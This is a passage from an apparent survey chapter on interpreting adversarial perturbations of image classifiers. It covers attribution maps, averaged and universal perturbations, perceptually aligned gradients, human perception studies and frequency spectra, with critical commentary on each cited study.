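| Credit map | How much the change there contributes to the attack's success | Undo parts of the perturbation, or repeat the attack on some regions only |
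| Class map | How the model's local evidence for each class changed | Apply the final layer separately at each position of the feature grid |

These maps can differ even for a simple model. In the earlier linear model with weights (3, −1, 0.5), the best maximum-norm attack has a flat change map, but its three changes add 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to the score.

### Where the pixels changed most

The norm strongly affects how evenly a perturbation spreads, and a sum-norm budget lets the attacker concentrate it. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) tested whether attacks do better if they concentrate the budget where the model is most sensitive. They attacked ten defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, limiting the average change per colour value to 4/255 and the change to any single value to roughly 12/255.

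To guide the attack, they first computed an importance map from the unperturbed image. The importance of a location is the size of the gradient of the true class's score there, averaged over the three colour channels. They capped extreme values and rescaled the map to an average of 1. They then added a reward to the attack's objective, which is, apart from a slight smoothing of the absolute value,

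$$R=\frac{1}{Db}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(M_i-1)\,|\delta_i|.$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values, $b$ is the average budget of 4/255, and $M_i$ is the importance of value $i$. The reward favours changes where importance is above average and penalises them where it is below average. The attack can still change every pixel, and no pixel gets a larger limit.

Unguided attacks put 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change into the most sensitive 10% of locations, which is close to an even spread. The guided attack put 19.2% to 30.4% there. It also fooled each of the ten models more often than the best unguided attack in the main comparison, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points.

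Both ranges depend partly on the attacks as well as the networks. Without the reward, Shirian and Vadaei's own attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each step, so it moves sensitive and insensitive pixels equally far. That probably explains much of the even spread. At the concentrated end, if a tenth of the values change by 12/255 and the average change is 4/255, that tenth accounts for 30% of the total change. The guided attack on CIFAR-10 therefore came close to the most concentrated pattern the limits allow.

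The guided attack might have succeeded more often only because it spread its changes unevenly. To test this, Shirian and Vadaei took one model per dataset and replaced the importance map with altered versions. A randomised map shuffled the importance values among locations, an inverted map reversed their order, and a smoothed map blurred them.

| Map guiding the attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Success, ImageNet | Share of change in the most sensitive 10%, CIFAR-10 |
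|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Randomised | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| Original | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

The randomised map produced between 31% and 43% of the full improvement, depending on the dataset, even though it contains no information about which locations matter. An uneven spread therefore helps on its own, and the correct map adds 5 to 10 percentage points. The smoothed map did nearly as well as the original, so the benefit does not depend on a few isolated pixels with very large gradients.

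On CIFAR-10, the attack using the inverted map moved its changes away from the sensitive locations and still beat the unguided attack. Change maps can therefore mislead, since anyone using this one to find what the model responds to would look in the wrong places.

The controls may also contain more information about the model than they seem to. Shuffling the map should remove any preference for sensitive locations, yet the share of the change at those locations rose from 10.7% to 13.7%. The inverted map penalises changes at the most sensitive 1% of locations, but these received 1.35% of the total change, up from 1.16% without guidance. A likely reason is that the penalty removes changes only where the attack's own gradient is too weak to override it. If so, part of the improvement with the shuffled map also comes from placing changes where the model is sensitive.

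Concentrating the perturbation more heavily on sensitive locations can make the attack less successful. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight of the reward from 0.35 to 1 increased the share of the perturbation in the most sensitive locations from 28.2% to 30.2%, but the success rate fell from 20.6% to 14.7%. The importance map describes the gradient at the original image, and other pixels may become more useful as the attack moves away from it. On an ImageNet transformer, a version of Auto-PGD designed for the sum norm had a success rate of 69%, compared with 36% for the guided attack.

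### Which changes the attack needs

A perturbation that covers the whole image may change many more pixels than it needs to. *DDSA* (2026) reports that a 60-step PGD attack kept a success rate above 98% when it could change only 40% of the pixels. These pixels were selected using integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Another selection might also have worked, so the result doesn't show that the attack needs those particular pixels.

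Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, deal with such substitutes by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine that the players join a team one at a time. Each player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, with $r(S)$ the payoff that a group $S$ achieves, it is

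$$\phi(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[r(S\cup\{i\})-r(S)\big].$$

Suppose a perturbation consists of three changes, A, B and C. A and B have no effect separately but together raise the wrong class's score by 6, and C always adds 1. In half of the orders in which the changes can be added, A comes before B and adds nothing. In the other half it comes after B and adds 6, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. B also gets 3 and C gets 1, for the correct total of 7. If we instead removed one change at a time from the finished perturbation, we would credit A and B with 6 each and C with 1, for a total of 13.

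Wang and colleagues first apply this rule to regions of the image. They divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid and measure how large a perturbation must be to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. They repeat the attack many times, each time allowing changes in a different set of regions. A region gets credit if a smaller perturbation is enough when the attack can change that region. An attack needs at least some pixels to change, so they add a border to the image that the attack can always change.

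For one portrait of a girl, the maximum-norm attack changed the whole picture about equally, but the credit was mainly on her face. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the maps for Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks on the same images overlap. They rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and compared the two maps' values at each location. They then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, so identical maps score 1. Across three networks and four datasets, the average overlap was 0.68 to 0.76 for credit maps and 0.47 to 0.67 for change maps.

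Each of these averages comes from only ten images. Two unrelated maps, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, would score about 0.5, and most of the change maps score barely higher. The credit maps agree better, as we would expect if they depend less on the norm. However, Wang and colleagues cropped every image to its object, so credit maps of different photographs might also look alike. Comparing credit maps from different photographs would show how much of the agreement is specific to the image.

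The regions that get credit can also depend on the choice of payoff. The supplement to *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* compares credit for reducing the size of the perturbation with credit for changing the model's scores. The two usually picked out the same regions, such as a dog's head or a horse's body, but differed for a potted plant. A region can therefore contribute a lot to one finished perturbation even if another attack could succeed without it.

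Researchers can also study location by keeping the pattern fixed and moving it around the image. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made adversarial patches at many positions in ImageNet photographs. One patch covering about 5% of the image fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random and on 46% when placed on the object. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the figures were 36% and 39%. The pattern was the same everywhere, so the optimiser cannot have caused the difference. But a patch on the object also hides part of it, and separating that effect from the pattern's would require a test with a plain grey patch. Kimhi and colleagues also found that many positions on the object were not especially vulnerable.

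### Pixels that work together

Pixels may contribute little on their own but a lot as a group. To find such groups, Wang and colleagues take one finished perturbation and undo parts of it. The players are now blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and the payoff is the target class's score minus the true class's score. The interaction of a group is its credit when treated as a single player minus the sum of its members' separate credits. If four neighbouring blocks have a large interaction, whether positive or negative, the method merges them, then merges the resulting groups in the same way. Wang and colleagues call the final groups perturbation components.

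Their definition of interaction misses cooperation that stays inside the group. It detects only effects that involve at least two members of the group and something outside it. In the example with A, B and C, A and B achieve nothing separately and 6 together, but their interaction is 6 − (3 + 3) = 0, because each one's credit already includes half of what they achieve together. To measure the cooperation between A and B, we would have to compute each one's credit with the other absent, which gives 6 − (0 + 0) = 6.

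The components may therefore not be the cooperating groups the paper describes. They also don't correspond to recognisable parts of the image. In the portrait of the girl, one component covered her neck, her hair and some other areas.

Even so, the components differed consistently between standard and adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues counted a component as on the object if most of its pixels were on the object. They removed each component in turn to see whether it had mainly lowered the true class's score or raised the target's. They used Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and ten bird species from the CUB dataset.

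| Images and network | On the object, standard | On the object, adversarially trained | Mainly lowers true class, standard | Mainly lowers true class, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 90.4% | 34.9% | 55.3% |
| VOC, ResNet-34 | 66.2% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 63.1% |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 89.2% | 31.6% | 48.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 63.8% | 80.8% | 62.8% | 77.9% |
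| Birds, ResNet-34 | 69.0% | 78.6% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 84.9% | 58.2% | 82.8% |

In all six cases, adversarial training made attacks act more on the object itself and raised the share of their components that worked mainly by weakening the evidence for the correct class. One possible explanation is that a small perturbation to an adversarially trained network's input can still weaken the evidence for one bird but can't easily create evidence for a different one.

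The percentages for the standard networks are hard to interpret on their own. In images cropped to the object, the object may well fill more than half of the picture, so components scattered at random would often count as on it. Comparing networks avoids this problem because the same kinds of images are used for each, but some of the difference may come from the size of the perturbation. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and a more robust network generally requires a larger one. The same research group had cautioned in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) that it is unfair to compare interactions across perturbations of different sizes.

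### Where the class evidence changed

Many modern image classifiers end with two simple operations. The last block of the network produces a grid of feature vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$, each associated with one part of the image. Average pooling takes the mean of these vectors, and a linear layer turns the mean into one score per class. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that these two operations can change places. For class $k$, with weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, the score is

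$$z_k=w_k^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\Big)+b_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w_k^\top h_i+b_k\big).$$

The constant can move inside the sum because the average of $N$ copies of $b_k$ is $b_k$. The term in the last brackets is the local class score, the score the final layer would give class $k$ if it received only the feature vector at position $i$. The image's class score is exactly the mean of the local class scores. A researcher can therefore compute a class map for an existing model without retraining it.

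The local scores carry information about where objects are. Karjauv tested five ImageNet classifiers, each with a 7 by 7 grid. In about 94% of images, the true class scored highest in at least one cell that overlapped the object. Correct local scores can also be outweighed without any attack. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of images correctly, but the true class scored highest in at least one cell in 38.9%. Some of that gap is expected because a class has 49 chances to score highest in a cell but only one to score highest for the whole image.

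To show how an attack changes these scores, Karjauv ran a targeted PGD attack for 20 steps towards the class "sombrero" and recorded the highest-scoring class in every cell after each step. Cells flipped to "sombrero" one after another, until the flipped cells outweighed the others in the average. Karjauv gives only this one example and names neither the model nor the budget, so we can't tell how typical the pattern is.

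Suppose that each of the 49 cells at first favours the true class over the target by 4 points, and that a flipped cell favours the target by 10. Flipping 14 cells produces a tie, because they give the target 140 points and the other 35 give the true class 140. Flipping 15 makes the totals 150 and 136, so the target wins with fewer than a third of the cells flipped.

However, the number of flipped cells does not fully explain the outcome. If the target led by only 1 point in each of 39 flipped cells, it would still lose to the true class's 4-point lead in each of the other 10, by 39 to 40. The attack can also reduce the true class's lead in cells that never flip. If it cut that lead from 4 points to 1, five flipped cells with a lead of 10 would be enough, by 50 to 44. Mapping the change in each cell's lead is therefore better than showing only the winning class. Unlike the cells' probabilities,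 their leads average exactly to the corresponding value for the whole image.

The sequence of flips can result from a uniform shift of the whole representation, although Karjauv interprets it as evidence that the attack targets specific locations instead. If four cells favour the true class by 1, 3, 5 and 7 points and each step lowers every lead by 2, the cells flip one at a time in steps 1 to 4. The order depends only on the size of each cell's initial lead. A record of the leads would distinguish the two explanations, because a uniform shift lowers them all by the same amount.

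### From a flipped cell back to the pixels

A cell can flip because of changes to pixels outside the area it covers. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, but its feature vector depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field. According to *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), the receptive field of a cell in ResNet-50's last grid is theoretically 427 pixels wide, wider than the whole image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls off roughly like a bell curve with distance from the centre of the field. *Dead Pixel Test* fitted such a curve to ResNet-50 and obtained a size of about 65 by 62 pixels, or roughly two cells in each direction. Neighbouring cells therefore share much of their input, and one local change can flip several of them.

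Transformers mix information across the image even more, because their attention layers let each patch use information from the others. Karjauv counted how often the true class won at least one cell outside the object. For two networks with attention layers, Swin and MaxViT, this happened in 89.2% and 90.3% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, the figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%. Much of the evidence in the background cells had evidently come from the object. The figures for three convolutional networks started lower, at 34.5% to 55.3%, and fell less.

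Covering part of an image can change the class map, though. In a photograph of a garden spider on its web, ResNet-50 labelled the cells around the spider "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider, some of these cells changed to "garden spider". The same change occurred when Karjauv first removed the spider with an image generator and then covered the empty spot. The cover itself seems to have caused the change in this example, since there was no spider left to hide.

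The best evidence that predictions can change far from the altered pixels comes from networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tried to make such networks mislabel cars, pedestrians and other moving objects as background by changing only background pixels at least 100 pixels away from any of these objects. The attack gave the chosen wrong label to 65% of the targeted pixels in PSANet and 60% in PSPNet, two networks that use a lot of context, but 0% in FCN, an older design that uses less. At a distance of at least 150 pixels, it still succeeded on 47% in PSANet and 23% in PSPNet.

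The decomposition also requires a linear final layer. Karjauv instead trained a ResNet-18 with a three-layer classifier after the pooling. Its accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of cells on the object that gave the correct class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. The larger classifier may rely on combinations of features that no single cell contains. In such a network, the local scores no longer average to the image's score, and a class map could miss much of an attack's effect.

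A researcher can test whether the changes beneath the flipped cells caused the flips by restoring the original pixels there, keeping the rest of the perturbation and recomputing the local class scores. If the cells stay flipped, the changes elsewhere were enough. The reverse test keeps the perturbation only beneath the flipped cells, to see whether those changes are enough alone. Both tests avoid the problem with the covered spider, because a partly restored image still differs from the original by no more than the attack's budget.

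## Patterns that appear when perturbations are averaged, accumulated or split by frequency

A map of a perturbation shows where it acts, but not whether it adds anything recognisable. In most published pictures, a perturbation made for one standard network looks like coloured static, even after magnification, but researchers have found shapes in the static by combining many perturbations. They also separate perturbations into coarse and fine detail to see which a network is more sensitive to.

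Some of the static comes from the attack, because a maximum-norm attack changes an unimportant pixel as much as an important one. Training also contributes. Suppose a linear model takes two neighbouring pixels as input, and both have the same value $v$ in every ordinary image. Weights of (5, −3), (−3, 5) and (1, 1) all give a score of $2v$, so the three models are equally accurate on ordinary images. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the perturbation that raises the score most is (0.086, −0.051) for weights (5, −3) and (−0.051, 0.086) for weights (−3, 5). Each brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour, and an image full of such pairs would look like static. The average of the two perturbations is (0.017, 0.017), an even brightening that matches what all three models measure in ordinary images.

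### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged perturbations across real networks. They suspected that perturbations look like static because gradients are noisy and because each network learns only some of an object's useful features. If the noise differs between networks, averaging should reduce it and also piece the features together. Their averaged perturbation for an image $x$ is

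$$\bar\delta(x)=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\delta_k(x+\eta_{k,r}),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation that an attack finds for network $k$, and $\eta_{k,r}$ is a small amount of random noise added to the image beforehand. With $K=270$ networks and $R=10$ noisy copies, each average combines 2,700 perturbations. Menn and colleagues computed such averages for 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, using untargeted attacks. One attack was the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start.

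The averages contained outlines of sharks, frogs and other objects from the original photographs. Twelve people assigned one of the 20 classes to each averaged perturbation from the basic iterative method. They chose the original class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, classified 56% of the averages as the original class, but only 5.5% of the perturbations made for ResNet-50 alone.

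Menn and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by −1 and rescaled them to the brightness and contrast of a typical photograph before showing them to people. They inverted the perturbations because an averaged untargeted perturbation resembles a photographic negative of the object. Adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of the object's features, which they call the masking effect. Each pixel could change by at most 0.02, so a stripe of brightness 0.8 on a background of 0.2 would lose only about 7% of its contrast, while a faint texture whose pixels differ by 0.04 could disappear. Masking may therefore weaken faint textures more than the outlines that people recognise.

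Clipping could have caused the resemblance. A white pixel cannot become brighter, so clipping a perturbed image to the valid range leaves only darkening there, which inversion turns bright again. Menn and colleagues avoided this by leaving the images unclipped. They also found outlines without the added noise, and in smaller tests with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of following gradients. Within the object's outline, averaging raised the cosine similarity between perturbations from different gradient-based attacks from 0.13–0.31 for a single network to 0.43–0.64. The outlines are therefore unlikely to come from one attack's settings. They might still partly reflect how any network of this type processes edges, whatever it has learned. Repeating the procedure on untrained networks would test that.

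Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable part of each averaged perturbation fools networks. They split the perturbation along the object's outline and set every remaining change to +0.02 or −0.02. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Changing only the area inside the outline reduced their accuracy to 32–37%, depending on the attack, while changing only the background, which was slightly larger, reduced it to 61–69%. Random changes of the same size across the whole image had no effect.

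This experiment shows that the part of the perturbation on the object matters most. But it separates the parts by location, so the area inside the outline also contains any unrecognisable changes the attack made there. A stricter test would compare this part with an unrecognisable perturbation from a single network, placed inside the same outline at the same strength.

### What the average leaves out

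An average over 270 networks emphasises what their perturbations have in common, which may be a small part of what fools any one of them. In the two-pixel example, the average perturbation, rescaled to the full budget of 0.1, raises the score of the model with weights (5, −3) by 0.14, whereas that model's own best perturbation raises it by 0.58. The shared pattern matches what the model measures in ordinary images, but most of the best perturbation's effect comes from changing the difference between the pixels, which is always zero in ordinary images.

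Menn and colleagues' results suggest something similar for ResNet-50. They compared perturbations made for ResNet-50 alone with the averaged perturbations, again setting every change to plus or minus 0.02. None of the four networks below contributed to the averages.

| Network tested | Accuracy on original images | With ResNet-50's own perturbations | With averaged perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
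| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 64.0% | 16.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 12.5% |

The averaged perturbations fooled all four networks most of the time, so the shared pattern causes errors. ResNet-50's own perturbations fooled it every time, but they had much less effect on the other networks, and VGG-16 could not recognise the objects in them. Much of their effect on ResNet-50 therefore probably came from something other than the shared pattern.

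Averaging can make even a very faint shared pattern visible. Suppose each network's perturbation is the sum of a shared pattern and a network-specific part that is ten times as strong and unrelated to the other networks' specific parts. The shared pattern then accounts for only 1% of the perturbation's energy (its summed squares). Averaging over 270 networks shrinks the specific parts by a factor of about 16, so the average has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the shared pattern, and people might easily recognise an object in it. Testing one network's perturbation with the shared pattern removed would show how much that network's error depends on the pattern.

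Targeted attacks are harder to average. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, for example, so different networks' perturbations tend to cancel. Menn and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of similar classes, for which the networks were likely to agree. They attacked a photograph of a Siamese cat towards "tiger" and one of a hen towards "cock". The averaged perturbations gave the cat orange fur and clearer stripes, and gave the hen a larger, redder crest. They call this the generation effect, because the attack adds features of the target class. The pictures also magnify the changes. These two examples show that an attack can add recognisable features of the target, but not how often it does.

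### Building up one perturbation over many images

A pattern can also emerge from one network if a single perturbation has to work on many images. In an ordinary attack, the perturbation can exploit details of one photograph. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, instead looked for one perturbation that would push almost any photograph towards a chosen class. Their procedure has four steps:

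1. Choose a random "seed" photograph and about 255 others, none of them from the target class.
2. For the seed and a small batch of the others, compute the gradients towards the target class and combine them, giving the seed half of the weight.
3. Add a step in that direction to the perturbation, or in the opposite direction if that works better, and scale the perturbation back if its Euclidean length exceeds 10. Repeat from step 2 until the average probability of the target class reaches 80%.
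4. Refine the perturbation by feeding it to the network's convolutional layers. Multiply it by five where their average activity is high, delete it elsewhere, and return to step 2. Refine again after every 50 rounds, up to 300.

For VGG-16, the resulting perturbations contained recognisable parts of the target objects, such as nails and centipedes. Different seeds gave different arrangements of similar parts. Perturbations for three other standard networks also contained recognisable patterns. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the argument that standard networks represent objects in ways foreign to human perception.

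The perturbation was made without photographs of the target class or an image generator, so information about the target's appearance must have come from the network's weights. This is good evidence that a standard network has learned recognisable features of the class, but it does not show that the network mainly uses these features for ordinary photographs. The perturbation has to outweigh the contents of hundreds of unrelated images, so it may exaggerate whatever evidence for the class works across all of them.

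The procedure also influences what people see, because the refinement step deletes everything in regions of low activity, including any unrecognisable pattern that helps to fool the network. Jalwana and colleagues chose the 80% threshold because it gave clear pictures, and they report that higher thresholds tend to give clearer ones. The refinement can't have created the shapes by itself, since a perturbation towards "nail" showed them before that step. Testing the deleted parts separately would show whether the network also responds to patterns that people can't recognise.

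In a follow-up, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) made a single perturbation for a whole class, for instance to make a network classify ostriches as zebras, and trained it to leave predictions for other classes unchanged. With a maximum-norm budget of 15/255, such perturbations worked on 71% to 86% of new images on average, depending on the network. The restriction worked only partly, since they also caused 24% to 37% of images from other classes to be classified as the target class.

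When Akhtar and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size and ran the attack on VGG-16 until it worked on every test image, features of the target class appeared without any refinement step. Repeated runs gave different perturbations with the same features. These features were clearer when the original and target classes were less alike, the opposite of what Menn and colleagues expected from averaging. The difference makes sense because an attack on one network can converge on a single depiction of the target, whereas an average mixes many.

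### Recognisable perturbations of adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks can give recognisable patterns without averaging. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared them with standard networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs sorted into broad groups such as dogs and birds. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of the standard networks looked like noise. With a large budget, PGD produced images that often looked like members of another class when run on adversarially trained networks, but still looked like noisy versions of the original when run on standard ones.

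The budgets in these pictures were much larger than those used in training.

| Images | Norm | Budget in training | Budget in the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 0.016 | 0.125 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| ImageNet groups | Maximum | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| ImageNet groups | Euclidean | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large could alter an image's true class. If the attack has redrawn a dog as a bird, a network that labels the image a bird hasn't been fooled. The comparison between the networks is still fair, because the attacks on the standard networks had the same budgets. Those attacks didn't turn images into other objects, so the comparison shows that adversarial training changes the directions to which a network responds.

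Menn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training has an effect similar to averaging, because it penalises large gradients. In the two-pixel example, a Euclidean attack with a budget of 0.1 changes the score by 0.58 if the weights are (5, −3) but by only 0.14 if they are (1, 1). Adversarial training therefore favours the equal weights, although both models give the same answers on ordinary images. On this account, a cleaner picture does not necessarily mean the network has started to use different features. The network would have to change features if it relied on the invisible brightness signal described earlier, because an attack within the budget can reverse that signal completely.

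Much of the evidence that these networks see more like people do consists of pictures, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured the resemblance by comparing networks' gradients with the directions in which an image becomes more probable according to a separate estimate. The similarity rose with robustness at first, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse link by training classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients, and the classifiers became substantially more robust. The two properties are clearly connected, but recognisable perturbations don't prove that a network is robust, and those of at least one defence misled readers into thinking it was.

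Another problem with pictures of gradients from standard networks is that one can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier's loss or accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret showed this in 2021, according to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026). For example, suppose we add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores, but the gradient of every score changes by $\nabla g(x)$. We could choose $g$ to make these gradients look like almost anything. An attack that follows the gradient of the loss would be unaffected, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. A gradient picture therefore needs a label saying which quantity was differentiated.

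### People's responses to small perturbations

If perturbations contain features that people also use, even a small perturbation might influence people's judgements. The early evidence conflicted. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often predict a network's label for images made to fool it, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) argued that the agreement was weak and varied between people and images. The agreement fell almost to chance when experiments controlled the choice of images and answer options. Many of the earlier images also had visible patterns that people could use to guess the label.

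*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used subtler changes to natural photographs. In the main experiments, people saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. The photograph might show an omelette, so neither answer was obviously right. One experiment compared a perturbation towards the named class with the same perturbation flipped left to right, which keeps its size and texture but misaligns it with the photograph. Another compared perturbations towards two different classes and asked about each class in turn, so a general preference for the less distorted image could not explain choices that changed with the question.

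Across three such experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people chose the version that the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. In the experiment with two target classes, people chose it on 52% of trials at a perturbation budget of 2/255, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. We would see these rates if people followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%, and both guessed on the rest.

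The effect is therefore real but tiny. Perturbations carry some information that people are sensitive to, though networks either respond to it far more strongly or also respond to something else. Most of the perturbations came from attacks on several networks at once, which would favour shared patterns much as averaging does. A follow-up test with separate perturbations from a convolutional network and a transformer also found small effects (51.5% and 52.5%). When people compared images from the two networks directly, they preferred the transformer's by a wider margin. The transformer's perturbations followed edges more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly with the strength of those edges.

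### Sorting a perturbation by frequency

Frequency analysis can describe a perturbation without anyone having to recognise a shape in it. The Fourier transform writes one colour channel of the perturbation as a sum of waves:

$$\hat\delta(u,v)=\sum_{a=0}^{M-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1}\delta(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ua/M+vb/N)}.$$

Here $\delta(a,b)$ is the change to the pixel in row $a$ and column $b$ of an image with $M$ rows and $N$ columns. The squared magnitude $|\hat\delta(u,v)|^2$ is the energy of the wave that completes $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ across it. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as neighbouring pixels that alternate between lighter and darker. Plots of the spectrum usually put the low frequencies in the centre, as *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) does. Summing the energy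 in rings around the centre gives a curve of energy from low to high frequency.

A spectrum measures how sensitive the model is to each frequency, which can differ from how much the model uses that frequency on ordinary images. In the two-pixel example, the weights (5, −3) are the sum of an even part, (1, 1), and an alternating part, 4 × (1, −1). The alternating part contains 16/17, or 94%, of the energy of the best Euclidean perturbation. Ordinary images in this example contain no such alternation, so the spectrum would make the model appear to rely on fine detail that never affects its answers on them.

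### Why convolutional networks favour high frequencies

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared perturbations for four kinds of network in experiments on CIFAR-10. Ordinary convolutional networks slide small filters across the image and use the same weights everywhere. The other networks had image-wide filters, small filters with different weights at each position, or connections between all pixels. Only the perturbations for ordinary convolutional networks had energy strongly concentrated at high frequencies.

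Their explanation uses the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a filter confined to a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. Small filters therefore let high frequencies through, but a network that uses them need not favour high frequencies. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels passes mostly low frequencies. Fine detail in the training data must also be useful for the task. The experiments support this, because the types of network did not differ in this way on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail.

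Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested more directly which frequencies the networks use. They added a hidden signal for each class to the training and test images, at low, medium or high frequencies, and measured accuracy without any attack. The table gives the results for linear networks with three hidden layers, which score 35% to 41% without the added signal.

| Type of network | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
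|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Image-wide shared filters | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small filters, not shared | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| All pixels connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

The signals had different strengths at different frequencies, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Networks with small shared filters used the high-frequency signal far better than the other networks did, and their perturbations also contained more high-frequency energy. This supports using the spectrum of a network's perturbations as a rough guide to which signals that type of network learns easily.

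The spectrum also changed as a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Early perturbations were fairly large and mostly low-frequency. As accuracy improved, they became smaller and moved towards high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that networks learn coarse features before fine ones, and take it as evidence that perturbations reflect what a network has learned. That seems plausible, but the result comes from one type of network on one dataset. Removing high frequencies from ordinary test images at each stage of training would show whether the network's reliance on them grew at the same time.

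Perturbations for vision transformers were lower in frequency than those for a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy, and replacing the transformers' one shared layer of small filters lowered the frequencies further. The attack still fooled every network on nearly every image, so moving a network's sensitivity to lower frequencies did not make it robust.

### The data and the method also affect the spectrum

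In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on ImageNet were most sensitive to low and middle ones. To see which frequencies matter in training, they removed parts of the spectrum from the training images and tested the networks on normal images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. Because this experiment involved no attack, it is better evidence of which frequencies networks use than a perturbation's spectrum is. However, it shows what networks need in order to learn, rather than what a trained network relies on.

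*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that the spectrum depends on both the dataset and the model, and that robust models shift it towards low frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD on models that take both images and text, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies in one test and high frequencies in another. Both attacks were effective at a budget of 8/255. An attack that concentrates on one band when unrestricted may therefore also work well when confined to another.

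A perturbation's frequency spectrum depends partly on the attack. Maiya and colleagues note that the sign function in maximum-norm attacks converts some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. For example, it turns a smooth wave into a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at frequencies above the original. The search method also affects the spectrum. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusted an image generator's latent code and obtained much smoother perturbations than attacks that adjusted pixels directly.

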